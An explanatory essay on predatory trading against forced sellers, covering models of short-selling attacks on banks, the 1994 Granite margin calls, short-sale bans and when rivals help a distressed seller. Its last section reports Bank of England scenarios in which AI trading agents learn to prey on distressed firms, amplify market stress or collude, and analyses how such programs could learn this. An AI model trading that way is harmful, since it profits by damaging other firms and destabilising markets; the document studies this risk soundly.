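A short seller can also bring about distress without trading the assets that the victim will have to sell. Brunnermeier and Oehmke (2014), in *Predatory Short Selling*, model an attack on the shares of a bank that pays for long-term assets with short-term debt. Its short-term creditors watch the share price. They withdraw their money if debt, D, becomes too large a fraction of debt plus the market value of the shares, E. The bank must therefore keep

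D / (D + E) ≤ γ,

where γ is the most leverage the creditors will accept. If the share price falls too far, the bank has to sell assets early and repay debt with the proceeds.

In the paper's main example, the bank's assets will pay 100 if it holds them to the end, but only 60 if it sells them now. It owes 68, so its shares are worth 32. Its leverage is 68%, and its creditors' limit is 70%. The bank reaches the limit if the market value of its shares falls to 29.1. Beyond that point, every 10 of assets it sells brings in 6 and costs the shareholders 4.

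The table applies the paper's formulas to this bank. The last column gives the true value of the shares after the forced sales.

| Market value of the shares | Assets the bank must sell | True value of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 29.1 | 0 | 32.0 |
| 26.0 | 12.2 | 27.1 |
| 24.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| 20.0 | 35.6 | 17.8 |
| 15.0 | 55.0 | 10.0 |
| 8.6 | 80.0 | 0 |

Short sellers who drive the market value of the shares down to 26 have damaged the bank, but they still lose money, because the true value is now 27.1. At 24 the two values are equal. Below 24, the true value falls faster than the market value, so further short selling is profitable. It continues until the bank has sold all its assets for 60, which leaves the shareholders with nothing and the creditors with a loss of 8. The same bank can therefore end up with shares worth 32 or worth nothing, depending on whether an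 attack pushes the market value below 24.

Banks fall into three groups according to their debt as a share of what their assets will eventually pay. Below 60%, a bank is safe because it could repay its creditors even if it sold all its assets at once. Between 60% and 70%, it is vulnerable, and either survival or full liquidation is possible. Above 70%, it is in what Brunnermeier and Oehmke call the doomed region, where full liquidation is the only stable outcome.

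The vulnerable group exists because the bank's assets fetch only 60% in a quick sale, which is below the creditors' 70% limit. If they fetched 75%, selling them would repair the bank's finances quickly enough that an attack would always lose money. The model therefore fits banks with illiquid assets and short-term debt better than ordinary companies.

Short sellers may contribute less to the failure of the doomed banks than the paper suggests. Brunnermeier and Oehmke state that such a bank could usually survive by selling only part of its assets if short selling were restricted. But suppose the bank owes 68 against assets worth 95, so its leverage is 71.6%. If it sells assets worth 10 for 6 and uses the money to repay debt, it owes 62 against assets of 85, and its leverage rises to 72.9%. Each sale takes it further above the limit, so under the paper's leverage rule it fails even if nobody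 sells short.

Whether a vulnerable bank collapses depends largely on whether short sellers act together. A single short seller able to lower the market value of the example bank's shares by more than 8 could start the collapse alone. The presence of such a trader makes liquidation certain for some banks that would otherwise only be vulnerable. A large shareholder who refuses to sell, or a rich buyer who supports the price, has the opposite effect. Brunnermeier and Oehmke therefore predict that a bank is easier to attack when its large shareholders are short of money themselves.

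Ordinary shareholders could also destroy the bank by selling in a panic, much as depositors do in a bank run, but they would be worse off than if they had all kept their shares. Short sellers at least break even, and they make a profit if they sell on the way down. For that reason, Brunnermeier and Oehmke think a short-selling attack is more likely than a panic.

The model's weak point is that creditors leave because the share price has fallen, even though everyone knows the assets will pay 100. Brunnermeier and Oehmke assume this reaction rather than derive it, on the grounds that real creditors are less certain and treat the share price as information about the bank. Campello, Matta and Saffi model a similar inference explicitly. In their model, speculators who know nothing about a firm can profit by shorting its stock, because investors take the lower price as bad news and may refuse to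 finance even worthwhile projects, which lowers the price again. Both mechanisms require that outsiders cannot tell an attack from genuine bad news.

### Lenders who set the price

When Alder's shares trade on an exchange, Alder and its bank can both see their price. Many assets have no such price. Suppose Alder instead owned rarely traded bonds, and the bank had to estimate their value. If the bank marked them at $95, Alder's equity would be 15.8% of their value, above the 15% minimum. At $94 it would be 14.9%, and the bank could make a margin call, so a $1 difference in the bank's estimate would be enough to force a sale.

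Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that a lender may have a reason to choose the lower mark, because it can then sell the collateral early. Their example is Granite Partners, one of three related hedge funds managed by David Askin that collapsed in 1994. The brokers who sold complicated mortgage securities to the funds also lent them the money to buy the securities, valued the securities and held them as collateral. Sweet (2001), the federal judge in the lawsuits that followed, set out the evidence in *Primavera Familienstifung v. Askin*. Much of it was disputed, and he stated that his summary did not amount to findings of fact.

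The funds were in serious trouble before the margin calls. Interest rates had risen in February and March, and Askin had acknowledged a loss of about 20% for February after first reporting 2%. Between March 28 and 31, eleven brokers demanded more than $131 million. The funds could provide about $49 million and filed for bankruptcy on April 7.

The dispute over marks is clearest for the broker Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ). On March 28, DLJ's own valuations showed no shortfall in the funds' accounts. Its staff had heard rumours about other brokers' margin calls. They discussed how hard it was to tell what the securities would sell for, and thought the firm should price them conservatively to protect itself. On March 29, DLJ priced them again and demanded $9.2 million from Granite Partners and $2.9 million from a sister fund, Granite Corporation. The funds alleged that the correct figures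 were a shortfall of $5.4 million for Granite Partners and a surplus of $2.3 million for Granite Corporation. On the morning of March 30, DLJ raised its demands to $14.5 million and $12.3 million, and that afternoon it took over the securities in both accounts.

The funds also challenged the prices at which the brokers liquidated. DLJ credited them with about $180.8 million for 33 securities, and by March 31 it had sold 23 of those for more than it had credited. Merrill Lynch invited other brokers to an auction but not its institutional customers. It bought some of the securities itself and resold three that day to a customer at a mark-up of almost $500,000. An expert for the funds estimated that the two brokers had credited them with 13% to 14% less than fair value. Merrill replied that it had invited the most active dealers because that was the best way to get a good price.

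If the allegations are true, low marks hastened the collapse and made it more expensive. That wouldn't show that the brokers caused it, since the funds had large losses and could meet less than half of the margin calls. A frightened lender might choose the same mark as a predatory one. Either way, the borrower has to sell and may have little time to argue. Brunnermeier and Pedersen say Granite was given less than 24 hours.

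### Were the short sellers right?

The main objection to all these accounts is that short sellers may be exposing an insolvency that already exists. They look for weak banks, so when a bank's shares fall and its creditors leave, investors may simply have learned that it was insolvent. Brunnermeier and Oehmke agree that short sellers are normally useful because they correct prices that are too high. Their model also assumes the point in dispute, which is that the bank's assets would have paid 100.

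Suppose instead that the assets would only ever have paid 60. With debts of 68, the bank was insolvent all along. Short sellers still attack, creditors still withdraw, and the bank still sells everything for 60. These events alone therefore can't show whether the attack caused the bank's failure or the bank was already insolvent.

The difference shows up later in how much the assets pay their buyers. A payout of 100 means the bank was solvent and the attack destroyed it, while a payout of about 60 means the short sellers were right. A government rescue or a general recovery could also raise the value of bad assets, so the comparison should include similar assets that nobody had to sell.

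Resale prices are a rougher test, and the results for the Granite securities are mixed. DLJ's quick resales at higher prices suggest that it had credited the funds with too little. But DLJ sold the last ten securities for less than it had credited, and Merrill lost about $700,000 overall on the nine it had acquired.

Bans on short selling provide another test. If attacks are endangering solvent banks, a ban should make those banks safer, and the weakest should benefit most. In *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability*, Beber, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) examined 25 countries during the crises of 2008–2009 and 2011–2012. They found that estimated default probabilities instead rose more at financial institutions covered by a ban than at others, and that the increase was larger at the more vulnerable ones.

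Regulators tend to ban short selling when banks are already in danger, which could produce this result by itself. But the result held when Beber and colleagues compared institutions of similar size and risk. It also held when they used each regulator's behaviour in 2008 to predict its decision in 2011, so that the prediction didn't depend on how banks were doing in 2011.

By contrast, *The Impact of the 2011 Short-Sale Ban on Financial Stability* (Arce and Mayordomo, 2016) found that the Spanish ban reduced banks' default risk compared with that of non-financial firms. The ban lowered the probability of default at banks where short sellers had built up larger positions beforehand. This is close to what the predatory model predicts, but the evidence comes from one ban in one country.

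Beber and colleagues' wider sample provides stronger evidence, but it is a more direct test of bans than of predation. A ban also makes shares harder to trade and may alarm creditors, and either effect could outweigh the benefit of stopping an attack. Their results are therefore good evidence that bans didn't make banks safer in general, but weaker evidence that no solvent bank was under attack.

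## The case that solvent traders help a forced seller

Some economists expect solvent traders to help a forced seller for profit, not out of generosity. A forced sale makes an asset cheap, so traders can make money by buying it.

Suppose Alder must again sell a million shares, starting at $92, and every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1. A third firm, Cedar, has spare cash, thinks the shares are worth $92 and intends to keep any it buys. It buys 500,000 while Alder is selling. The price falls to $87 instead of $82, and after repaying the bank, Alder has $9.5 million left instead of $7 million. Cedar has paid an average of $89.50 a share, so by its own estimate it has gained $1.25 million.

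### Friedman's argument

In 1953, writing about currencies, Milton Friedman made the general argument that profitable speculation makes prices steadier. A speculator makes money by buying at low prices, which raises them, and selling at high prices, which lowers them. Stein (1987), in *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation*, quotes Friedman's remark that calling speculation destabilizing is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". The Tokyo Foundation's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) calls this a Darwinian model, since speculators who buy high and sell low lose money.

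Other economists soon produced counterexamples. *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* (Ljungqvist, 1993) gives one, along with a case in which Friedman is right. When shocks to money supply growth persist, speculators buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, which makes exchange rates more volatile. When the shocks are temporary, speculators buy the weak currency because they expect it to recover, which steadies the exchange rate. A margin call is a temporary shock, so Friedman's argument should apply well to forced sales.

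The predator in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's two-trader example is harder to reconcile with Friedman's argument. That trader sells eight shares at an average of 108 and later buys at an average of 105, so it sells high and buys low, as Friedman requires. Yet the price falls to 100, when it would have stopped at 108 without the predator. Brunnermeier and Pedersen therefore present their model as an example of destabilizing speculation, though they accept that large traders steady prices most of the time.

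Cedar faces a similar temptation. If it waited until Alder had finished selling, it could buy its 500,000 shares as the price rose from $82 to $87 and gain $3.75 million instead of $1.25 million. Friedman's argument gives a good reason to expect buyers eventually, but Alder needs them before it finishes selling.

### Announcing the sale

Cedar also has to know why the price is falling. Suppose the shares are worth $92 if Alder is selling only because it needs cash, and $82 if it is selling because it has learned something bad about the company. A buyer who thinks these equally likely will pay no more than $87. If Alder can show that it is selling only to meet a margin call, the same buyer might pay $92 less a small discount for risk.

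Sunshine trading means announcing a sale in advance to attract buyers. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, find that this typically lowers the announcer's trading costs. In their analysis, the announcement identifies the trade as carrying no private information and helps buyers and sellers arrive at the same time.

The effect on everyone else is ambiguous in the model, but others might lose. For example, if half of all sellers are short of cash and half have bad news, buyers pay all of them $87. Once the sellers who can prove they are short of cash do so, buyers will offer the rest only $82, including any who are short of cash but can't prove it.

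Buyers need proof that a sale is forced, because a seller with bad news about the asset would also like to claim that it was meeting a margin call. An index fund selling on a published schedule can easily convince them. A hedge fund might have to show its accounts, which would show possible predators exactly what it owns.

More recent theory supports openness for a different reason. Cespa and Vives (2025), in *Market opacity and fragility*, show that when traders can't see the flow of orders, firms that step in to supply liquidity do so less effectively. The traders who face the highest costs may then trade most intensely, and a small shortage of liquidity can turn into a flash crash. In their model, more transparency about orders and more dealers who are always present both raise total welfare. But their result concerns transparency across a whole market, so it doesn't settle whether one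 distressed fund should reveal its position.

### When rivals compete to buy

In one case of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's own model, everyone learns of the forced sale and nobody preys on the seller. This follows from the rule that a large trader should buy while the other large traders hold little and sell while they hold a lot.

Suppose there are I large traders, of whom I_p are solvent. Each holds x shares and may hold at most x̄. Before the sale, the others hold (I − 1)x shares from any one trader's point of view. Afterwards the distressed traders hold nothing and the other solvent traders are full, so the others hold (I_p − 1)x̄. If that second number is larger, shares will become more expensive, and each solvent trader should start buying at once. The condition is

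x / x̄ < (I_p − 1) / (I − 1).

With three traders and one in distress, the threshold in Proposition 2′ is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or one half. If the traders have filled less than half their capacity, the two solvent ones buy immediately and the price rises throughout the forced sale.

A variation on the earlier numbers shows how much this can help. As before, there are 40 shares, each eventually worth 140, and each share traded moves the price by 1. Three traders each hold 4 shares and can hold up to 10, so they are at 40% of their capacity and the price starts at 112. While the distressed trader sells its first two shares, the two solvent traders buy four each, and the price rises to 118. While it sells its last two, they buy two more each, and the price reaches 120.

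The distressed trader receives 468 for its four shares. They were worth 448 at the starting price, and a secret sale with nobody else trading would have brought in only 440. Together, the solvent traders pay 28 more than if both had waited for a secret sale to finish. But if one waited while the other bought as planned, the one that waited would pay 702 for its six shares instead of 698.

The threshold falls as more traders are in distress at once. Among ten large traders, it is 89% if one is in distress, 67% if three are and 44% if five are. If only one solvent trader is left, the threshold is zero, and that trader preys regardless of how much spare capacity it has.

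A seller can gain from announcing its sale even if the solvent traders prey on it at first. With three traders, one of them in distress, the formulas in the paper put the seller's break-even point at about 71% of capacity. Between 50% and 71%, the solvent traders sell at first but switch to buying soon enough that the seller receives more than it would by selling in secret. Above 71%, the seller should hide the sale if it can.

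### How long the price stays down

Factors other than spare capacity can turn a rival into a buyer. *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (Schöneborn and Schied, 2007) studies a seller with a short deadline and competitors who know about the sale and have longer to trade. The competitors either buy from the seller or sell alongside it, depending on how many there are, how much time they have and how trades affect the price. Whether the seller should announce the sale or keep it secret depends on which it expects them to do.

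The important property of the market is its resilience, meaning how fully and quickly the price recovers after a trade. Suppose that selling a million shares in one day holds the price $10 below $92, but the price recovers completely as soon as the selling stops. Alder has to sell its million shares in one day and would receive $82 each if it traded alone. Birch starts with no shares, wants to end with none, and has four more days than Alder to trade.

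Birch's best plan is to buy 400,000 shares from Alder on the first day and sell 100,000 on each of the next four. The price is $86 on the first day and $91 afterwards, so Birch earns $2 million, and Alder receives $4 million more than it would have without Birch. Birch is in effect selling Alder time, and competition would lower the price Alder pays for it. Four firms like Birch would together buy 640,000 shares, and Alder would receive $88.40 a share. With a very large number of firms, the share price would approach $90, which is what Alder would have received if it had had five days to sell.

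Now suppose the price doesn't recover at all. If Birch is the only rival, it does better by selling first, as in the original example. Having many rivals doesn't help Alder either, because their selling pushes the price almost immediately to its final level. If that level is $82, Alder gets $82 for every share, whereas in a secret sale the price would fall gradually and Alder would average $87.

Most markets lie between these extremes. A seller that hides loses all of the temporary fall and, because the price declines as it sells, an average of half the permanent fall. A seller that announces to many rivals with plenty of time loses the whole permanent fall but very little of the temporary one. Announcing is therefore better if the temporary fall is more than half the permanent one. If the permanent fall is $4 and the temporary fall is $6, Alder gets $84 a share by hiding and about $88 by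 announcing. If the permanent fall is $8 and the temporary fall is $2, it gets $86 by hiding and about $84 by announcing.

A sale that conveys no information about the asset's value should have mostly temporary price impact, which favours announcing the sale. But the price may take days to recover, and for a rival that must close its positions by the evening, the impact might as well be permanent. For much the same reason, the predators in Campbell and Nutz's model, who must close their positions by the seller's own deadline, never help the seller.

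### Favours between regular traders

Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan's *Episodic Liquidity Crises* works out when large traders who deal with each other repeatedly will refrain from predation. In each round of the model, either of two traders may have to trade a large block before a deadline.

If the solvent trader and the distressed seller met only once, the solvent trader would prey. Both would sell quickly at first, and the predator would then buy back before the deadline. In this model, faster selling lowers the price further, so the race costs the two of them money overall. The predator gains only 50% to 80% of what the victim loses, and the rest goes to whoever trades with them. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the predators' gains exactly offset the victims' losses, so agreeing not to prey would leave the traders as a group no better off.

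Suppose predation costs the victim $10 million and earns the predator $6 million. Two traders who are in distress equally often should prefer a truce, because each gives up $6 million when the other is in distress and saves $10 million when it is in distress itself. If one is in distress only half as often as the other, it gives up $12 million for every $10 million it saves, so it would rather prey even if it is very patient. With these numbers, and if distress is rare, a truce requires the safer trader to be in distress at least 60% as often as the other.

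The traders also have to care enough about the future. In Carlin and colleagues' main case, a trader who preys once ends the truce for good. By their formula, if each trader has a 50% chance of distress in any round, a truce holds as long as both value the next round at least 67% as much as the current one. If the chance is 10%, they must value it about 93% as much, because a trader who helps another may wait a long time for help in return.

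Cooperation is hardest to sustain when a forced sale is large, because the profit from preying grows with the square of the sale's size while the value of future cooperation stays the same. Carlin and colleagues therefore describe an arrangement in which traders leave small forced sales alone, prey on very large ones, and then return to cooperating without punishing anyone. In their example, sale sizes follow a normal distribution. When the incentive to cooperate is only just strong enough, traders prey on sales larger than 1.37 standard deviations, which is about 17% of forced sales.

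Traders who meet in several markets have more to lose from ending a truce, so they can sustain one even when contact in a single market would not be enough. Truces then break down less often, but a breakdown affects all of those markets at once.

A high permanent impact makes predation more aggressive in a single encounter, but it also increases the loss that the two traders can avoid by cooperating. Carlin and colleagues therefore expect truces to be most common in markets where permanent impact is high and temporary impact is low. Such markets would seem liquid most of the time but become extremely illiquid when a truce failed.

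None of this protects an outsider like Alder, which might never be able to return a favour. Carlin and colleagues point out that the insiders could charge an outside client to trade through them instead of preying on it. The client would be willing to pay up to the full cost of the predation it avoided.

Carlin and colleagues cite suggestive evidence. Battalio, Ellul and Jennings studied stocks that moved to a different part of the New York Stock Exchange floor. Trading costs rose around the move, but brokers who moved with the specialist (the dealer responsible for the stock) paid less. This supports the idea that relationships affect the price of liquidity, though the brokers weren't in distress. In August 2004, rivals complained that Citigroup had sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. They said it had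 broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. That sounds like a breakdown in cooperation, but the account includes no forced seller whom Citigroup was exploiting.

### The cost of idle capital

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's main reply is that solvent traders don't keep enough idle capital because it is too expensive to hold. In Proposition 7, they work out how much these traders hold.

Let π be the probability that one of the I traders becomes distressed. If the others won't learn the size of its position, each trader with at least two rivals fills this fraction of its capacity beforehand:

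x / x̄ = 1 − π / I.

If they will learn it, each trader is a little more cautious and fills 1 − π/(I − 1). The threshold below which nobody preys on a single distressed trader is 1 − 1/(I − 1). Since π is less than 1, both fractions exceed this threshold, so the solvent traders always prey.

With three traders and a 10% chance of distress, each trader fills 97% of its capacity if positions stay secret and 95% if they don't. Both figures are far above the 50% at which predation begins, and even a 90% chance of distress would lower them only to 70% and 55%.

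The last two figures are below the seller's break-even point of 71%, so the solvent traders would prey on the seller and the seller would still do better than by selling in secret. This limits the reply, because Proposition 7 proves that predation occurs but not that it always hurts the victim. In this example, though, predation does hurt the victim at more realistic probabilities.

A more serious limitation is that the model has only one size of forced sale. Real forced sales range from a small reduction in a position to the collapse of a large fund. Traders might keep enough capital to absorb small sales, which happen often and would cover the cost of holding it, but not enough to absorb a collapse. Carlin and colleagues also expect cooperation to fail in a collapse, although for a different reason. Proposition 7 is therefore a strong argument against relying on solvent traders in a large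 liquidation, but a weaker one against expecting their help in an ordinary forced sale.

### Which account fits a particular sale

Solvent traders' spare capital is probably the most important condition to check. Outsiders can rarely see how close these traders are to their own risk limits, but they can sometimes see signs of it, such as dealers cutting their holdings or lenders raising margin requirements across a market. The number of firms selling at once also matters, because each additional distressed trader means one fewer buyer.

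The number of rivals is easier to estimate, but a count can be misleading if it includes firms that plan to hold nothing by the end of the day.

To measure resilience, an analyst can take ordinary large trades that carry no news and see how much of the price change disappears and how long that takes. The analyst then has to compare this recovery time with how long rivals can hold a position. If prices usually recover in two days, rivals that can hold for a week are potential buyers, while those that can hold for only an hour are potential predators.

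Repeated contact is common in markets where a few dealers trade by telephone, as with many corporate bonds, and much less common on an anonymous exchange. Having few dealers makes a truce easier to keep, but it also means less competition if the truce fails. The other dealers may help a dealer making a moderate forced sale, but they probably won't help a hedge fund that is closing for good and whose bonds they already own in large amounts.

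## The arguments over whether learning traders would find predation

A learning trader would face the same market as any other solvent trader, but nobody would have told it about margin calls or predatory trading. Some Bank of England officials worry that rewarding it for profit could be enough to lead it to predatory trading. However, there are good statistical reasons to doubt that a program could learn predation from its own trading.

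### What the central bankers claim

The fullest version of the worry comes from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagines two "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out their own trading strategies. One, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and trades towards that value. The other, "Flo", studies who is about to buy or sell. Hall points out that a trader like Flo will sell an asset that is already cheap if it expects much more selling. The predator in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's two-trader example does this when it sells its last five shares below 110.

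Hall then argues that Flo might also learn to make sudden shifts in supply and demand larger or more likely, because it can profit from them even though they hurt Val. At the extreme, it might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and amplify any shock. Nobody would see this tendency on an ordinary day. Hall calls the analysis an extended thought experiment and says he is describing possible future programs, not anything he sees in markets today. According to Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

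Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, made two similar claims in *Engaging with the machine* in October 2024 (Breeden 2024). She said that a trading model built to make money could learn the value of amplifying an outside shock to prices. She also said that when traders with borrowed money already have to sell, some models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' algorithms and strategies. The second claim is close to Brunnermeier and Pedersen's definition of predatory trading. Breeden presented both as possibilities and didn't think the Bank needed to change its approach yet.

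The Committee gave its collective view in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It describes a scenario in which advanced models, trading with more autonomy than they have now, might learn that periods of stress give them more chances to profit and act to make stress more likely. The Committee doesn't estimate how likely this is or describe any program that has done it. It also says AI could improve risk management, so that price falls harm fewer firms with borrowed money. Predatory traders would then have fewer firms to target.

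In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue more broadly that a financial institution in a crisis puts survival ahead of profit. It can stay in the market and supply liquidity, or it can run, selling assets and withdrawing credit. AI can work out the better choice very quickly. It stays after a small shock, which steadies the market, but runs after a large one. Since the first to leave loses least, many programs may sell at once, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. This is closer to a panic than to an attack, because the programs sell to protect their own firms, but it would leave a distressed trader with even less time to find buyers.

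All of these are scenarios. Some involve selling alongside a forced sale that is already happening, and others involve causing one.

### Why a reward for profit might be enough

As with Birch and Alder, a reward for profit doesn't count the victim's loss. Human traders have the same financial incentive, as Hall acknowledges, but they may also worry about their reputation, expect to need a favour later, or dislike ruining someone. Such concerns restrain a program only if its designers build them in or if preying on others reduces its later profits.

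The two-trader example also poses no obstacle to learning by trial and error. Each extra share sold early adds to the predator's profit, so a program never has to accept an average loss on the way to a larger gain.

The program also does not need any concept of distress. It might learn to sell when the price has been falling steadily and to buy back when the selling slows. That rule would hurt Alder as much as a deliberate plan would, and the program could learn it from all kinds of price falls. Hall describes high-speed trading algorithms that already try to predict other people's orders. Some analyse the order book, and others send small orders to see how the market responds. In "back-running", an algorithm first trades against a large institutional order, then quickly reverses its position and trades in the same direction as the institution.

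Competition between firms could also select for predatory strategies. Hall notes that capital moves to whichever traders perform best, and though he is writing about Val, the same should be true of Flo. If twenty firms deploy differently trained programs and three of them happen to sell early in forced sales, those three will tend to earn more and attract more capital. This could happen even if none of the three had enough evidence to tell a good strategy from good luck.

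By the same reasoning, learning traders would help the distressed trader when helping is more profitable. In the earlier example of three large traders at 40% of their capacity, the solvent traders profited most by buying from the start. A learning trader there would tend towards buying, which would benefit the distressed trader. The argument from reward therefore gives a reason to expect predation only where it is the most profitable response, such as when most solvent traders are close to their position limits.

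### How many forced sales would it take?

The predator in the two-trader example gains 32 on average, but in a real market random price movements would change the result every time. Suppose these movements give the payoff a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of 100, which is about what a trader holding ten shares would see if the price typically moved by 10 points.

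A program has to choose between selling all eight shares early and waiting. It tries each action in n forced sales and compares the average payoffs. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance is likely to throw the comparison off, is

100 × √(2/n).

A common test for telling a real difference from luck is that it should be at least two standard errors. Setting 32 equal to two standard errors gives

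n = 2 × (200/32)² ≈ 78.

The program therefore needs about 78 episodes of distress for each action, or 156 in total. If it met four suitable forced sales a year, this would take 39 years.

Smaller steps are harder to detect. The table compares selling some shares early with selling none, using the gain formula from the two-trader example and the same standard deviation of 100.

| Shares sold early | Average gain | Episodes needed for each action |
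|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 1,422 |
| 2 | 14 | 408 |
| 4 | 24 | 139 |
| 8 | 32 | 78 |

This weakens the argument that a program could work its way up one share at a time. Each step raises its profit, but random price movements hide the gain from the early steps. If the program ever tried selling everything, it would notice the advantage much sooner.

Even after 78 episodes of each action, the measured difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching that threshold would require about 158 episodes of each. But a learning trader doesn't have to meet it before acting, and usually favours whichever action has the higher estimate so far. Early selling would have the higher average about 76% of the time after ten episodes of each action, and 59% of the time after only one of each.

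The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the standard deviation were 30 instead of 100, about seven episodes of each action would be enough. If the predator could start before the distressed trader and sell short, its gain in the earlier example would be 144, and about four of each would be enough. Carmona and Yang's predator usually earns more in turbulent markets, but the standard deviation is also higher there, which would make it harder for a program to learn from those earnings.

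Episodes of forced selling are rare if only the collapse of a large fund counts, but investors' stop-loss orders and changes to share indices force smaller sales all the time. A program could train on these smaller sales and apply what it learned to a large fund. What it learned might not carry over, because many traders compete around a published index change, while a collapse may leave only a few solvent firms.

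### Hidden positions, changing markets and costly mistakes

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators know who has to sell, but a learning trader may see only that the price is falling. Suppose one in four similar-looking falls comes from a forced sale, and selling early gains nothing on average in the other three. The average gain from selling early drops from 32 to 8, and the learning trader needs 1,250 episodes of each action instead of 78. Because such falls are four times as common as forced sales, learning takes about four times as long. But if selling early loses more than about 11 on average in the other three, it is unprofitable overall. The distressed trader may also hide its sales, as in Moallemi, Park and Van Roy's model, which makes forced sales even harder to distinguish from other falls.

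High-speed trading firms and hedge funds that trade by computer model told the Bank of England, which summarised their views in April 2025, that a model that trades on its own needs much more good data than one that only predicts prices, and that such data are scarce in many markets. A model that trades on its own has to estimate an asset's value, set the timing and size of its trades, and account for how others are reacting. Neural networks may also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data. A forced sale from ten years ago may be a poor guide to the next one if the large traders, their position limits and their lenders have all changed.

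Continual updating would help a program adapt, but it risks "catastrophic forgetting", a problem Hall discusses in which new training can completely overwrite what a neural network learned before. A program that learned to prey on distressed traders during one bad week might lose that behavior over several calm years.

Experiments in a live market also cost money. With the numbers above, selling early would do worse than waiting in about 41% of one-to-one comparisons, even though it does better on average. A risk manager who saw a program take several large losses selling into a falling market, and couldn't tell why it was selling, might well switch it off before it had learned anything.

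Causing distress is much harder to learn, because Birch earns nothing unless it sells the roughly 588,000 shares needed to trigger Alder's margin call. A program in Birch's position that trades in blocks of 100,000 shares must sell six times in a row. If waiting currently has the highest estimated value, and the program explores in 10% of its steps by picking buying, selling or waiting at random, the chance of a sale at any one step is one in 30. The chance of six in a row is about one in 729 million.

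A program that could sell 600,000 shares in a single order would find the strategy far more easily, though a firm's limits on order size might block such an order. A program that had already learned to sell into falling prices would also find it more easily, because its selling would sometimes push another trader into a margin call and the resulting profit would reinforce that behavior. Still, the Committee's scenario, in which models make stress more likely, is harder to reach by blind trial and error than Breeden's, in which models amplify a shock.

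### Simulators, past data and language models

These objections apply mainly to a program that learns from its own live trades. Firms have other ways to train one.

A simulator could produce thousands of forced sales quickly. It could also run the same episode twice with the same random price movements, once with an early sale and once without. Comparing the two runs would cancel out much of the noise, so the program would need far fewer episodes. But a program could learn predation in a simulator only if the simulator included traders who might have to sell. A firm might include them for a good reason, such as testing how its own positions would fare in a crisis, and so make it possible for a program to learn to prey on others. If the firm trained several programs together, let their orders move the price and gave each one a margin requirement, the programs could put one another into distress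 without anyone scripting a forced sale.

The simulator's accuracy limits what a program can learn this way. If the simulator exaggerates how quickly prices recover, the program may learn to buy too early. If it leaves out other firms that might buy, the program may learn to trade as if prices overshoot more than they would in a real market.

Past data are more realistic, and they cover many assets and many firms' forced sales, so a program can learn from far more episodes than its owner ever traded through. Hall cites research suggesting that neural networks can predict short-term price movements from order book data. Such predictions could be enough for a program to learn to sell ahead of others. Past data are less useful for learning to cause distress, because they don't include the effect of the program's own orders.

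Language models may not need to discover predation by trading, because they could learn about it from text. Economists have published models of it, and journalists have written about the firms that allegedly traded against Long-Term Capital Management. A language model that had learned from such accounts could suggest selling the assets a troubled fund holds before it had traded through a crisis. It could also read news reports about which funds were in trouble, which would partly solve the problem of hidden positions. Noise would then favor predation, because a program that starts out with the strategy needs evidence to give it up, and in a noisy market it could take decades to find out that the strategy doesn't work.

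The same text also includes laws against market abuse and reports of traders who broke them. Hall is cautiously optimistic that developers could train a trading program to respect a regulator's rule book. But much predatory trading is lawful, so a program that followed every rule might still do it.

The shortage of forced sales is therefore a strong argument against expecting predation from a program that starts with no knowledge and learns only in a live market. The argument is much weaker for a program trained in a detailed simulator or built on a language model. For those programs, the important questions are whether the simulator resembles a real market and whether the model acts on what it has read.

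### How much trading is autonomous so far?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, published their newest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the survey's main figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% of those had deployed some. Many had agents with limited freedom: 46% used agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% used agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades within a year.

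The survey measures the use of learning traders only indirectly. It covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, so its averages may not reflect the high-speed trading firms and hedge funds most likely to use learning traders. A firm might also not describe a specialised program like the Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden as an AI agent. The previous survey, in 2024, covered AI more broadly. Breeden reported that 11% of nearly 120 firms were using AI for algorithmic trading and another 9% planned to within three years. Those figures could include models that only predict prices for a conventional trading program, so they don't show that autonomous trading has since declined.

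Evidence about trading firms also suggests caution. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that they were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work, not for fully autonomous trading. A Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Breeden (2026) wrote in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

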